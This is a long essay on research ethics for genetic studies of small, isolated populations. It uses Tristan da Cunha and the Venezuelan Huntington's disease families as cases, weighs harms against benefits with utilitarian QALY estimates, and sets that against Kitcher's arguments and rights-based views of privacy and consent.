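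Models can also score grant applications. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) tested six fairly small models on 2,267 British applications. Scores from one of them, Gemma 3 27B, had an average correlation of 0.19 with individual reviewers' scores, compared with 0.24 between reviewers. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.22 on Swedish fellowship applications from 1994. The highest correlation, 0.33, came from a model given only titles and summaries. Both tests measure agreement with human reviewers, so a model does better by matching them even when they are wrong.

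These tests don't show whether people or machines can forecast the health benefits of basic research. Machine-learning experiments usually produce results within days, while assessing the 101 promising papers took about twenty years of follow-up.

### Tristan da Cunha

The invented island resembles Tristan da Cunha, a British territory in the South Atlantic. It had 299 people when researchers examined them in the 1990s, all from one extended family with 28 founders. Scientists have twice expected a major medical discovery from the island.

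The first time was in October 1961, when the volcano on Tristan da Cunha erupted and the whole community took refuge in Britain. According to *The ‘Guinea Pigs’ of Tristan da Cunha*, researchers working with the Medical Research Council, a public funder, believed that the islanders held the secret to good health. The Council set up a Working Party to coordinate the investigations. That December, a government minister told Parliament that nearly all the islanders had colds, some had influenza or bronchitis, and three elderly people had died (Hansard, 1961). The islanders had little resistance to viruses common in Britain.

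The studies soon multiplied. The papers listed in Wellcome Collection's *Tristan da Cunha Working Party* cover respiratory infections, chromosomes and immunity. Some doctors, administrators, reporters and members of the public began to ask whether it was right to subject the islanders to so much medical scrutiny. The islanders were a colonial population who had just lost their homes, so refusing can't have been easy. They went home in 1963, but the investigators followed them, and the ethical arguments continued, largely out of public view, until 1973.

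Riches, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Health-related Research on Remote Islands in the South Atlantic Ocean*, found ten papers from the 1960s about the evacuated islanders, most of them descriptive. Several studies from this period aimed to improve the islanders' own health, including work on tuberculosis and tooth decay, but none of the research revealed a secret of good health.

The second expectation concerned asthma. One of the founding couples may have had the disease and passed it on to many of today's islanders. A Toronto-led team examined the population, and Sequana Therapeutics, a San Diego company, analysed its DNA. In May 1997, Sequana announced that it had found a mutated gene that contributes to asthma, the first anyone had identified. The Los Angeles Times' *Asthma-Related Gene Found in Study on Small Island, Firm Says* reports that the researchers had confirmed the gene's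 effect in people from the United States, Canada and Australia.

Sequana had applied for a patent and was selling the information exclusively to Boehringer Ingelheim, the German drug company that had paid for the research and planned to develop medicines and tests. Sequana did not publish the gene's sequence or say which chromosome it was on, so other scientists couldn't check the claim.

The patent later described two genes on chromosome 11, but subsequent papers on the islanders reported evidence for other locations in the genome. In *Variation at DENND1B and Asthma on the Island of Tristan da Cunha*, Duffy, Siminovitch and colleagues (2019) tested DNA from 269 islanders for 43 variants that earlier research had linked to asthma or allergy. Neither of Sequana's genes was on the list. Only one variant, near the gene *DENND1B* on chromosome 1, had a statistically significant association with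 asthma. Each copy multiplied the odds of asthma by about 2.6, and ten of the 12 islanders with two copies had the disease.

The effect disappears outside the island. An analysis of UK Biobank data from 15,500 people with asthma and 106,000 without it found an odds ratio of 0.9999, or practically no effect. In the first European study of the variant, the version associated with asthma on Tristan had even seemed protective. Known risk variants didn't explain the islanders' asthma either, since islanders without the disease had higher genetic risk scores on average than islanders with it.

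Duffy and colleagues still suspect the gene, partly because laboratory work shows that the variant alters immune cells. The variant's effect may depend on a person's other genes or surroundings. But they write that they "cannot therefore definitely implicate" the gene. No approved asthma drug has come from research on the island.

The islanders have gained little from being studied so often. Riches and colleagues found that 38 of the 68 health studies of British territories in the South Atlantic concerned Tristan, and that overseas researchers led 35 of those. Most aimed to explain diseases rather than improve the islanders' health. Some of the work became influential, and the asthma examinations may have helped individuals by diagnosing them. Only ten of the 68 studies mentioned ethics approval.

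The failure to find an asthma gene doesn't prove that looking for one was a mistake, because research can be worth trying even if it fails. Sequana's secrecy is harder to defend. Yakowitz argues that researchers need to share data because rivals catch mistakes that journals miss. In one of her examples, a prominent paper claimed that women who ate breakfast cereal were more likely to have boys, and the claim was discredited once other researchers could examine the data. Sequana's secrecy prevented that kind of check, so the islanders gave up some of their privacy for a result that outsiders couldn't test.

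### The Huntington's disease families

The search for the Huntington's disease gene is a much stronger argument for studying a small population. The disease gradually destroys parts of the brain, usually from middle age, and each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. An unusually large family with the disease lives around Lake Maracaibo in Venezuela. From 1979, Nancy Wexler, an American psychologist whose mother had died of Huntington's, organised a project to record the family tree and collect blood samples.

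In 1983, James Gusella, Nancy Wexler and colleagues reported that the Huntington's disease gene was on chromosome 4. The data from an American family gave odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of that location, but geneticists usually wanted at least 1,000 to 1. The Venezuelan data gave odds of about 5 million to 1. An international team identified the gene in 1993.

The discovery led to a reliable test, which lets people at risk learn whether they will develop the disease and lets prospective parents avoid passing it on. Most people at risk have chosen not to take the test. Treatments have been much slower to follow. Tetrabenazine, which the US regulator approved for Huntington's in 2008, reduces involuntary movements but doesn't slow the disease. Chemists had developed it decades before anyone found the gene. In 2021, Roche stopped dosing in a large trial of tominersen, a drug based on the gene,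 because the likely benefits didn't outweigh the risks.

In September 2025, the company uniQure reported that a gene therapy had slowed the disease by 75% over three years. The result came from comparing 12 patients on a high dose with untreated patients outside the trial. In November, uniQure said the US regulator no longer considered this comparison adequate for approval. At the end of 2025, 42 years after Gusella's paper, no approved treatment slowed the disease.

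Reviewers could have predicted part of the difference between Venezuela and Tristan. Huntington's is inherited in the simple pattern of a single-gene disease, while researchers have now linked more than 60 regions of the genome to asthma. A search for one powerful gene was therefore much more likely to succeed in Venezuela. On the invented island, the researchers could check for such a pattern by starting with a few volunteer families. But reviewers could not have predicted from the clear pattern in Venezuela that a treatment would take more than four decades.

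The Huntington's and Amish *APOC3* studies are poor guides for judging the next proposal, because people remember them for having worked. If researchers studied 100 isolated populations and made major discoveries in five, a textbook could describe all five without mentioning the other 95. Tristan isn't typical either, since people write about it partly because of its controversies. To estimate a success rate, reviewers would need a list of studies compiled without regard to their results, like the list of 101 promising papers.

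### Uses that nobody foresaw

Yakowitz argues that a study's data often turn out to be useful for something other than their original purpose. She thinks policymakers can't predict which data will contribute most to society, so they can't sort data collection into good and bad beforehand. She also favours broad access because it gives the best chance that someone will think of a new use.

One of Yakowitz's main examples was Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in 2008 to estimate flu levels from people's searches. She called it the "fastest and most geographically accurate way to monitor national flu symptoms". Google hadn't collected the searches to track disease, so a rule against gathering data without a specific purpose would have prevented the project.

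Flu Trends then underestimated the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and in the winter of 2012–13 its estimates were about double the official US figures. *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), by David Lazer and colleagues, reported that its estimates had been too high in 100 of 108 weeks. Official figures that were several weeks old were a better guide to current flu levels than Flu Trends was. The searches did contain some useful information, since Lazer's team got better results by combining them with the official figures. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

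This weakens Yakowitz's example more than her argument. She said that the value of data is hard to judge in advance, and her judgement of Flu Trends illustrates this. A more durable example comes from Tristan da Cunha. In 2011, modellers used records of a 1971 flu epidemic there to investigate how people could catch the virus twice in quick succession. Riches and colleagues included the study in their review.

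The chance of an unforeseen benefit is not enough to justify collecting data, because any dataset might turn out to be useful, and the same argument would justify collecting everything. Unforeseen harm is just as hard to rule out. The scientists who used the Havasupai's blood to study schizophrenia could have described their work as an unforeseen benefit of collecting it, but the tribe sued over that work.

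An unforeseen benefit might reach millions of people, while an unforeseen harm might fall on a few hundred. However, reviewers need evidence of how often each occurs, not just that it can occur. If they increase the island study's expected benefit to allow for unknown uses, they should also increase its expected harm of 7.5 QALYs to allow for unknown harms, because adjusting only the benefit would make the least predictable studies look best.

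Controlled access offers a compromise. A custodian can consider each new use when researchers propose it, and by then reviewers can estimate its benefit and harm. Some good ideas would be lost, since scientists who can't explore the data may never think of them, but the custodian can widen access later.

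## Adding up harms and benefits as a utilitarian would

The island study has an expected harm of 7.5 QALYs and an expected benefit of between 30 and 18,000 QALYs. The benefit is therefore between 4 and 2,400 times the harm, so a utilitarian who subtracts the harm from the benefit finds a net gain even at the low estimate.

If another population could supply 90% of the knowledge, the benefit in the low case falls to 3 QALYs, and the study does more harm than good. In the high case, the study still yields 1,800 QALYs.

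If reviewers aren't sure which case is right, averaging the cases strongly favours approval. Even with 90% of the knowledge available elsewhere, the expected benefit exceeds 7.5 QALYs if the high case has more than about a 1 in 400 chance of being correct, so a reviewer who is 99% sure that the study would do more harm than good could still have to approve it.

Rohrig and colleagues describe the rule that expected benefits must outweigh risks as a simple consequentialist approach, and report that it has little support in research ethics. Many critics object to adding up different people's gains and losses at all, but the calculation also raises problems for people who accept adding them up.

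### How large numbers dominate the total

On the earlier figures, the most the island could lose is 90 QALYs, which would happen if all 300 islanders suffered both exposure and stigma. The benefit grows with the number of patients, so it has no such limit.

Let p be the chance that a study helps anyone, N the number of people it would then help, g the gain to each, and H the total expected harm. The benefits exceed the harm when

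p × N × g > H

so the break-even chance is H divided by N × g. If each patient gains a single day of good health, a harm of 7.5 QALYs gives these results:

| People helped if the study succeeds | Break-even chance of success |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | 91% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 110 |
| 30 million | 1 in 11,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1.1 million |

Reviewers would need to be nearly certain of success to justify a study that might help 3,000 people, but a chance of about one in a million would be enough for a study that might help 3 billion. The more people a study might help, the more the decision depends on its chance of success, which is the input reviewers know least about.

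The total can also favour terrible studies. If a study killed all 300 islanders, each of whom would otherwise have had 40 more years of good health, the loss would be 12,000 QALYs, which is less than the benefit in the high case.

Segal and Wendler (2024), in *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks*, give a less extreme example. Ten competent adults agree to a study with a 50% risk of death and a 1 in 10,000 chance of slightly improving the treatment of a common illness. If each death means losing 40 healthy years, the expected loss is 200 QALYs. The expected benefit equals this loss if success would bring 2 million QALYs, or about a week of good health for each of 100 million people. Segal and Wendler accept that the social value of such a study could outweigh its risks, but still consider it unethical.

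A utilitarian can reply that these sums leave out most of the consequences.

### Money and biased estimates

The comparison so far leaves out the cost of the study. If it cost $3 million, and a health service could gain one QALY for every $20,000 it spent elsewhere, paying for the study would mean giving up 150 QALYs. That is 20 times the expected harm to the islanders and five times the benefit in the low case. A utilitarian could therefore reject the study in the low case as poor value for money, even without counting the harm to privacy, but in the high case the cost would hardly matter.

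Reviewers should also ask who made the estimates. The researchers know the most about the study, but approval would bring them grants and publications. Because the estimate multiplies six factors, small exaggerations compound. If the researchers overstated each factor by 30%, the product would be almost five times too high, and the true benefit in the low case would be about 6 QALYs, which is less than the harm. This could happen without anyone lying, because researchers tend to propose the studies they feel most hopeful about, so committees will often see proposals whose prospects have been overrated.

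The high case is harder to overturn. The researchers would have to overstate every factor by about 3.7 times, or one factor by 2,400 times. A 2,400-fold error is hard to imagine in the number of patients, but quite possible in the chance that a discovery leads to a treatment.

### The cost of lost trust

A study that people regard as an abuse can do damage far beyond its participants. After the Havasupai case, some members of the tribe were afraid to see doctors, and other tribes prohibited research altogether. *Lessons from HeLa Cells*, a review of policy on research with human tissue, describes how officials had to destroy millions of stored newborn bloodspots, the dried samples left over from routine screening of babies, after failing to take account of public opinion about them.

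Suppose the island study has a 5% chance of causing a scandal, perhaps because a newspaper reports that researchers worked out the disease risks of 60 people who had refused to take part. In the low case, the study's benefit exceeds its harm by 22.5 QALYs, so a 5% chance of losing 450 QALYs to a scandal would cancel the surplus. A scandal would do that much harm if 4,500 people put off seeing a doctor and lost an average of 0.1 QALY each, which is easy to imagine in a country of several million. In the high case, about 3.6 million people would have to lose that much to cancel the surplus.

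A scandal could also do damage by leading other communities to refuse to take part in studies. If the chance of a scandal is 5%, the scandal would have to prevent 20 studies with the same net value as this one to make this one a mistake. In general, the number is one divided by the chance of a scandal. It is the same in the low case and the high case, because if the island study is worth more, so are the similar studies that the scandal would prevent.

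Reviewers can therefore consider this part of the problem without knowing whether the study is worth 30 QALYs or 18,000. They need to judge how likely a scandal is and how many comparable communities could refuse to work with researchers because of it. The Havasupai case shows that refusals can spread, but one case isn't enough to estimate how far.

If lost trust counts as a harm, a false rumour about a harmless study can count as heavily as a real abuse. *Lessons from HeLa Cells* argues that public opinion shouldn't dictate policy on its own, partly because it may reflect misunderstanding or bias. For a utilitarian, the fear a rumour causes still matters if it keeps people away from their doctors, but correcting the rumour may be better than cancelling the study.

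### A utilitarian case for research ethics

The bioethicist Nir Eyal argues that utilitarianism supports most of the rules that protect research participants, though courses in research ethics often present those rules as a rejection of it. The rules preserve trust in medicine, and the requirement that a study be scientifically valid keeps researchers from wasting resources on useless work. To justify requiring consent, Eyal draws on John Stuart Mill, who argued that each person usually knows and cares the most about their own good, and that choosing for oneself is part of a good life. Respecting a right to refuse will sometimes prevent a valuable study, but it may still leave people better off over the long run.

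Eyal also thinks utilitarianism could improve on current practice, for example by counting harm to bystanders. On the island, bystanders include the 60 people who refused and the islanders' future children.

Utilitarians care about the total risk to everyone in a study as well as the risk to each person. This can work against small populations. Suppose researchers could learn the same thing from 10,000 people on the mainland, each with a 1% chance of exposure and a loss of 0.1 QALY if it happened. The total expected harm would be 10 QALYs, compared with 7.5 on the island. All else being equal, a utilitarian would choose the island, although each islander would lose about nine healthy days on average and each mainlander less than nine hours. Many people would prefer to spread the harm more thinly, even if the total were slightly larger.

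Eyal also points out that a committee may get the blame if a participant comes to harm, but nobody holds it responsible for patients who suffer because a study never happened or a treatment arrived late. If each day's delay to the study delays the treatment by a day, the island loses about 16 QALYs a day in the high case, so 11 hours of delay would do as much harm to health as the study is expected to do. In the low case, it would take about six weeks. Eyal doesn't conclude that review should be lax, since strict committees also discourage researchers from proposing harmful studies.

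The bioethicist David Resnik uses utilitarian reasoning to defend limits on research, including on what competent adults may volunteer for. If a volunteer dies or is seriously injured, the public may refuse to take part in research, and politicians may cut funding or impose excessive rules. Resnik argues that restricting risk can therefore produce a better balance of benefits over harms for everyone, though he thinks policy should also respect justice and individual rights. He has proposed that healthy volunteers should normally face no more than a 1% chance of serious harm, such as death or permanent disability, with exceptions for research that meets a compelling public health need.

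Resnik's argument is a form of rule utilitarianism, which judges general rules by their consequences and then judges actions by those rules. *Refined utilitarianism in practice* (2026) traces the idea to Mill, who thought people should avoid an action that belongs to "a class which, if practiced generally, would be generally injurious". A single lie may do some good, but everyone is worse off in a society where people lie whenever they expect good to come of it.

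The philosopher Philip Kitcher repeats a well-known objection in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). If the aim is to produce the best results, why not adopt the rule "keep your promises, except when breaking one would clearly do more good"? Adding enough such exceptions brings back case-by-case calculation.

The best answer is that people often can't tell when an exception applies. A research committee facing a 600-fold range of estimates can't easily tell, and the researchers have an interest in finding an exception. But this doesn't show which rule to adopt. A rule against any study that reveals something about someone who refused to take part would stop most genetic research on families. A rule that the low estimate of a study's benefit must be at least ten times its harm would also exclude the island study, where the ratio is four, but would allow many others. Utilitarians can compare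 such rules by their results over hundreds of studies, which are easier to predict than the result of one.

### When nobody would find out

If the researchers secretly read the records of the 60 refusers, they would have data on all 300 islanders instead of 240. If no one found out, the refusers would feel no distress and the public would lose no trust. Segal and Wendler point out that limits on risk based on public trust only work if the public finds out about a study and reacts badly. Such limits could permit an otherwise forbidden study if it were done in private, or during a war or pandemic when people weren't paying attention.

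Utilitarians can answer by counting the chance of discovery, as in the earlier estimate of harm. They can also count the extra anger that a cover-up usually causes. Suppose the extra records would raise the study's expected benefit by a quarter, and discovery would cause a scandal with a loss of 450 QALYs. In the low case, the records would add 7.5 QALYs, so reading them would do more harm than good if the chance of discovery were above 1.7%, and few researchers could be that sure of keeping a secret. In the high case, the records would add 4,500 QALYs, so reading them would be worthwhile even if discovery were certain.

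Another answer, from rule utilitarians, is that a hospital can't teach its staff a policy of secretly reading refusers' records and also keep the policy secret. If it let researchers do this whenever they felt sure they wouldn't be caught, many would be caught. This is a good reason not to adopt the policy, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with the intrusion when a researcher isn't caught.

Some utilitarians measure well-being by whether people get what they want, whether or not they know it. On that view, reading the records makes the refusers worse off even if they never find out. But the loss would have to be very large to cancel the study's surplus. In the low case, the surplus is 22.5 QALYs, so the loss would have to be as bad for each refuser as losing 137 days of good health. In the high case, it would have to be as bad as losing 300 years of good health, which is longer than anyone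 lives.

Segal and Wendler look for limits that don't depend on publicity. One of their arguments is that people have the power to consent because it serves their interests to control how others treat them, such as who may enter their home. An unlimited power would serve them badly, because they could mistakenly agree to something disastrous. Their consent therefore can't make a 50% risk of death permissible, whether or not anyone hears about the study.

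Their argument concerns people who agree, but it suggests a way to protect people who refuse. Control over one's medical records is worth much less if it doesn't apply to secret intrusions, so everyone has an interest in a power to refuse that covers them. A strict utilitarian can still ask why researchers should respect that power in a particular case where violating it would do more good. The argument therefore protects people who refuse only if the power matters beyond its effect on total harms and benefits.

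### Giving more weight to people who are worse off

Another way to protect a small group is to count its losses more heavily if its members are badly off. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism. If the islanders were poor and reviewers counted their losses double, the expected harm would rise to 15 QALYs, which is still only half the benefit in the low case. The weight would have to be more than four for the harm to outweigh the benefit in the low case, and more than 2,400 in the high case. Many of the patients are badly off too, and giving their gains extra weight could cancel out the adjustment.

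The islanders can expect to lose from the study even in the high case, whose assumptions make it look excellent for the world. In that case, the study has a 1 in 250 chance of leading to a treatment. Suppose that success would give all 90 sick islanders the treatment three years sooner, with the same gain of 0.05 QALY a year as other patients. Their combined expected gain would be about 20 days of good health, while the expected harm to the island is 7.5 QALYs, about 140 times as much.

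The researchers could change this by giving the islanders a more certain benefit. A clinic that improved the health of the 90 sick islanders by 0.1 QALY each would provide 9 QALYs, which is more than the total expected harm. A utilitarian would support the clinic only if the money couldn't do more good elsewhere. Someone who gives priority to the islanders could insist on the clinic as a condition of the study.

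### Kitcher's argument against some research

Kitcher asks what research does to people who are already disadvantaged. He imagines a society in which members of one group have worse lives than most, partly because people used to believe that the group was naturally inferior. Most people now reject that belief in public, but it hasn't disappeared. Scientists propose to study whether people with a characteristic C, which is common in the group, are naturally less suited to a desirable role R. Kitcher sets out five conditions:

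- (a) If people take the evidence to support the hypothesis, the old attitudes will partly return. If they take it to count against the hypothesis, the old attitudes won't weaken much further.
- (b) If the old belief spreads again, the group's lives will get worse, for example because governments withdraw social programmes. Unless the belief weakens further, the research won't noticeably improve their lives.
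- (c) People will think the hypothesis more probable than the most reliable methods of judging the evidence would imply.
- (d) The evidence will very probably be indecisive, so that those methods would give the hypothesis a probability of about 0.5.
- (e) The bias is so strong that most people will treat such evidence as nearly conclusive support.

Conditions (a) and (b) mean that the group can lose from the research but can't gain from it. Conditions (c) to (e) make the loss likely even if the hypothesis is false.

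For example, suppose there is an 80% chance that the evidence will be indecisive, a 10% chance that it will clearly support the hypothesis, and a 10% chance that it will clearly refute it. Because of the bias, the public will believe the hypothesis in the first two cases, a total of 90%. If the return of the old belief would cost each member of the group 0.1 QALY, the expected result for each is

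0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 0 = −0.09 QALY

The assumption that a clear refutation brings the group zero benefit is crucial. If a refutation did help, it would have to bring each member 0.9 QALY, nine times the possible loss, for the research to break even. Kitcher concludes that scientists shouldn't do such research, because they shouldn't pursue projects that they can expect to make disadvantaged people worse off.

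He suspects that some research on innate differences between races or sexes meets the conditions. His evidence is stronger for the last three than for the first two. He argues that since the nineteenth century, scientists have repeatedly announced a biological basis for inequality, the public has accepted it, and critics have later shown that the evidence was poor. For (a) and (b), he offers only a preliminary case and admits that confirming it would take detailed sociological work. If someone showed that refuting a stereotype improves people's lives, the argument would lose an essential part.

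Kitcher doesn't think his argument implies that Galileo and Darwin should have stopped, because they challenged beliefs that almost everyone held, and the public was biased against their conclusions. A scientist who claims to have found racial differences in intelligence may be challenging what academics say, but many other people already suspect that such differences exist. Kitcher also denies that a duty to seek truth would justify this research, since he thinks the duty to protect people whose lives already go badly is less controversial.

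Despite this, he rejects a ban. If a government prohibited research on race and intelligence, people would conclude that "official ideology has stepped in to conceal an uncomfortable truth", and the researchers could present themselves as heirs of Galileo. Kitcher expects withdrawing public money to have a similar effect. He doesn't have much faith in scientists' consciences either, because the people drawn to this research are the least likely to accept that his conditions apply to it. His main practical proposal is to study when open debate works well and why it sometimes fails.

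The island's disease study doesn't fit Kitcher's conditions well. Finding a gene that causes a disease doesn't imply that islanders are unsuited to anything, and good evidence could settle whether the gene causes the disease. But researchers could later use the same genomes to study whether islanders are less intelligent than mainlanders. If outsiders already looked down on the islanders, that study could meet all five conditions.

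### Replies to Kitcher

Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin argued in 2007 that Kitcher's advice could hurt the people it is meant to protect (summarised in Eigi 2012, *Two Millian Arguments*). They reasoned that if conscientious scientists leave a field, more of those who remain will think existing inequalities are natural and fair, and their findings will go unchallenged. They added that scientists can't foresee where their work will lead, so a duty to avoid certain topics could make it impossible to plan any long-term research. Kitcher replied that in some cases nobody else would take up the abandoned work, and that in others conscientious scientists could still expose the flaws in what the rest published.

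Both sides are making predictions, and which side is right probably depends on the field. If only one team has access to an island's data, its decision not to study intelligence may well prevent the study from being done. If the data are public, anyone can do the study, so restraint by careful scientists achieves much less.

*The Ethics of Inquiry and Engagement* presents Kitcher as saying that such research "should be prohibited", even when it promises to discredit racist or sexist views. "Prohibited" is misleading, because he argues against a ban. But the point about discrediting prejudice is serious. If refuting a prejudice does nothing to weaken it, as condition (a) states, Kitcher's argument implies that scientists who hope to refute it should stop too. Aikin and Talisse consider the proposal inadequate and suggest norms for how scientists and politicians should communicate controversial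 findings. Such norms directly address the bias in conditions (c) and (e), which concern how people interpret evidence.

Other critics think Kitcher doesn't go far enough. Victor (2013), in *Scientific Research and Human Rights*, argues that Kitcher's objection to a ban applies equally to an informal understanding among scientists. People who would call a legal ban a cover-up would say the same of a profession that quietly avoids a topic. Since both provoke suspicion, Victor prefers explicit limits, which at least give the group some protection. To the worry that regulation would hold back science, Victor replies that American biomedical research has thrived even as its rules have multiplied.

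Kitcher partly concedes the point about suspicion by admitting that even publishing an argument like his might be counterproductive. But the amount of suspicion also matters, and a law is a much easier target than thousands of separate decisions to work on something else. Victor would therefore need to show that the protection a law provides is worth the additional backlash.

Victor suggests modeling such limits on the American legal idea of disparate impact, under which an employment practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even if nobody intended this. An employer can defend the practice by showing the business needs it. In research, this would resemble applying the necessity test to burdens on vulnerable groups. However, a hiring rule affects people directly, while a scientific finding usually harms them through what others do with it. Regulators would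 have to predict those reactions, which is the same problem Kitcher's conditions raise.

Eigi also starts from Mill in defending open inquiry. She draws on the philosopher Helen Longino, who holds that a scientific community produces knowledge only to the extent that it has public places for criticism, responds to that criticism, shares some standards for judging it, and treats its members as intellectual equals. If researchers keep making claims about innate differences while ignoring their critics, others can refuse to accept those claims as knowledge without banning anything. A diverse community also notices more. For example, primatologists concentrated on aggression between male animals when most of them were men, and paid attention to a wider range of behaviour after more women entered the field.

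This convincingly explains how science can correct itself, but the bias in Kitcher's argument is mostly outside science. An employer who reads that islanders are less intelligent may never see the criticism published in a journal two years later. Eigi acknowledges the worry that open criticism works slowly while people need protection now. She answers that scientists can start rival research programmes based on different assumptions without waiting for the whole community to improve. That gives the public better findings but doesn't change how people interpret them.

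### A working group on behavioural genomics

In 2023, a working group convened by the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, considered social and behavioural genomics, a field that raises many of Kitcher's concerns. Researchers in the field look for genetic influences on traits such as anxiety, well-being and educational attainment. The group's 19 members included scientists who do this research and some of its critics. The Hastings Center's *New Report Makes Recommendations on Controversial Genetics Research* summarises where they agreed and disagreed.

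The members agreed that the research could improve social science and clinical trials by letting researchers account for genetic differences, and could help them understand how environment affects health. They also agreed that it could increase discrimination, distract governments from better ways of dealing with social problems, or encourage people to think that inequality is inevitable. They set stricter requirements for the kinds of research that worried them most, rather than trying to put these benefits and risks into a common unit.

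One such kind concerns traits that strongly affect social status or feature in stereotypes, such as intelligence, income, obesity and criminalised behaviour. Researchers who study these traits have greater obligations to work and communicate responsibly. The group was most concerned about studies that compare such traits between races, ethnic groups, or ancestry groups that the public could easily mistake for races. All 19 members seriously doubted that anyone could currently make such comparisons validly, and agreed that nobody should conduct, fund or publish one that isn't scientifically valid.

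A utilitarian can easily explain that requirement, since an invalid study can spread a stereotype without producing any knowledge to offset the harm. The members disagreed about what to allow if valid comparisons become possible. Some thought researchers should be free to do any valid study, while others would also require a compelling case that its benefits justify its risks. Kitcher's argument supports the second position, because a study can use sound methods, produce indecisive evidence, and still hurt people when the public treats that evidence as proof.

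The group also recommended ways to make misreading less likely. Researchers should justify how they define a population, repeat their analysis on data they have set aside, and compare members of the same family where possible, which helps separate genetic effects from differences in upbringing. They should state effect sizes in the abstract and include a box explaining how people should and shouldn't interpret the results. These measures take little effort, so they would pass the necessity test even if they prevented only a small part of the harm.

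If the island's researchers later used its genomes to compare the educational attainment of islanders and mainlanders, the study could fall into the group's most worrying category. The researchers would first have to show that the study could distinguish the effects of genes from the effects of attending a small island school, perhaps with a single teacher.

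## Whether benefits to many can override the rights of a few

Even when a study's benefits outweigh its harms on a utilitarian count, a rights theorist can ask whether the researchers may impose the loss of privacy at all. A case in O'Neil (2018), *Consent in Clinical Research*, shows why the risk of harm may not settle this. Researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital injected patients with live cancer cells without telling them what the injection contained or that it was not for their benefit. The researchers argued that the injection carried no serious risk, so the patients didn't need this information to protect themselves. O'Neil replies that they still infringed the patients' right to decide what happens to their bodies. The question for the island is whether people have a similar right over information about themselves.

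### What a right to privacy protects

In 1967, the legal scholar Alan Westin described privacy as people's claim to determine for themselves when, how and to what extent others learn about them. On this view, a researcher who reads a refuser's medical record takes away some of that person's control, even if the researcher never tells anyone. But relatives share much of their genetic information, so they can't all have full control of it. If refusers could stop their cousins from sharing the cousins' own genomes, the cousins could also stop the refusers from taking a genetic test, since the result would reveal something about the cousins. A right that let relatives block each other in this way would leave everyone with less control.

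Another answer is secrecy. On this view, people lose privacy whenever others learn about them, whether by reading a file or by inference. This explains why the refusers might object to inferences from a cousin's genome. However, someone can learn something private without doing anything wrong, as when a neighbour sees an ambulance outside a person's house.

A third answer is freedom from being used, which concerned Jonas when he compared research subjects to samples. If the researchers study only the 240 volunteers, a reader may be able to infer something about a person who refused, but the researchers don't need that inference. They would be using a parent who refused, though, if they reconstructed that parent's genome from the relatives' data to complete the family tree.

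The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1975 that privacy is a cluster of other rights, mostly over one's body and property, rather than a single right. In one of her examples, a man keeps a picture in a wall safe and a neighbour looks at it with an X-ray device. The neighbour infringes the man's right over the picture, and Thomson saw no need for a further right to explain the wrong.

Her approach is useful even to someone who thinks she went too far, because under it an objector must name the right at stake. Researchers who open a refuser's medical record break the confidence in which the refuser spoke to a doctor. It is much harder to name a right that they infringe by reading a willing cousin's genome. Reconstructing the refuser's genome falls between these cases, because the researchers use only information that others gave them, but they use it to learn about someone who refused.

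### How much force the right has

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), treated rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal. Suppose a researcher could prevent leaks of two people's medical records by secretly reading a third person's record. Someone whose goal was to minimise privacy violations would read it. Nozick would forbid this, because the third person's right limits what the researcher may do even when violating it would reduce the total number of violations. He argued that there are only separate people, not a larger social being that accepts a small loss for a greater gain, and that the person who bears the loss doesn't get the gain.

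An absolute constraint is hard to accept because it would forbid reading one record even to save a million lives. Nozick left open whether rights may be violated to prevent a moral catastrophe.

At the other extreme, reviewers could treat privacy as a strong interest and weigh it against everything else. However much weight they gave it, small benefits to enough patients could outweigh the loss, even if each patient gained only a minute. The same is true of giving extra weight to people who are badly off.

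Thomson defended a view between these in *The Realm of Rights* (1990). She held that people may infringe a right if doing so would produce enough good, and that more stringent rights require more good. Someone who infringes a right permissibly may still owe the other person something, such as compensation. Thomson also required the good to be suitably distributed, so small gains to many people do not add up to enough. This requirement is the main way her threshold differs from a heavy weight, and it makes the threshold depend on whether and when we may add up different people's gains.

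The main objection to thresholds is that any cut-off looks arbitrary. If the threshold for opening the refusers' records were 1,000 QALYs, a study worth 999 would be forbidden and one worth 1,001 allowed, though the refusers would suffer the same intrusion either way. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander has pressed this objection. In practice, researchers with two studies worth 600 QALYs each could also get over the threshold by submitting them as one.

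The usual reply is that a boundary can be real without being sharp. Michael Moore, who defends thresholds, compares the problem to the puzzle of how many stones make a heap. One stone is not a heap and a million stones are, although nobody can say which stone makes the difference. The threshold can also rise with the size of the intrusion. Since combining two studies would intrude twice, it would then offer no advantage.

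This deals with the precise number but doesn't explain why the right should give way at all. A better explanation starts from what people owe each other. If a refuser would be morally required to accept a certain loss to bring about a certain benefit, they have a weaker complaint when someone else imposes that loss. Lazar's *Limited Aggregation and Risk* uses a similar idea to decide which competing interests count. Reviewers can argue about whether a refuser would have this duty, although the answer won't give them an exact figure. Such a duty wouldn't fully justify imposing the loss, since people may have a right to decide whether to do what they ought to do.

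### Whether small gains add up

In 1977, John Taurek argued that the number of people on each side of a choice does not matter in itself. He imagined a drug that could save either one person who needs the whole supply or five people who need a fifth each. Taurek thought it permissible to save the one and said he would be inclined to toss a coin. He reasoned that no one would suffer the combined loss of five lives. Similarly, if the island study succeeded in the high case, no one would receive the combined gain of 4.5 million years of good health, which is made up of 55 days for each of 30 million patients.

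Most people find this hard to accept when the choice is between one life and a million. In *Numbers without aggregation*, Henning (2023) tries to explain, without adding up anyone's interests, why we should usually save the larger group. If a lifeboat can reach either one castaway or two others, each of the three deserves an equal say in where it goes. If they all vote to save themselves, the two win. On the island, a vote among everyone affected would let 30 million patients overrule 300 islanders every time. But Henning limits the argument to rescues and says it doesn't extend to actively harming some people to help a larger number.

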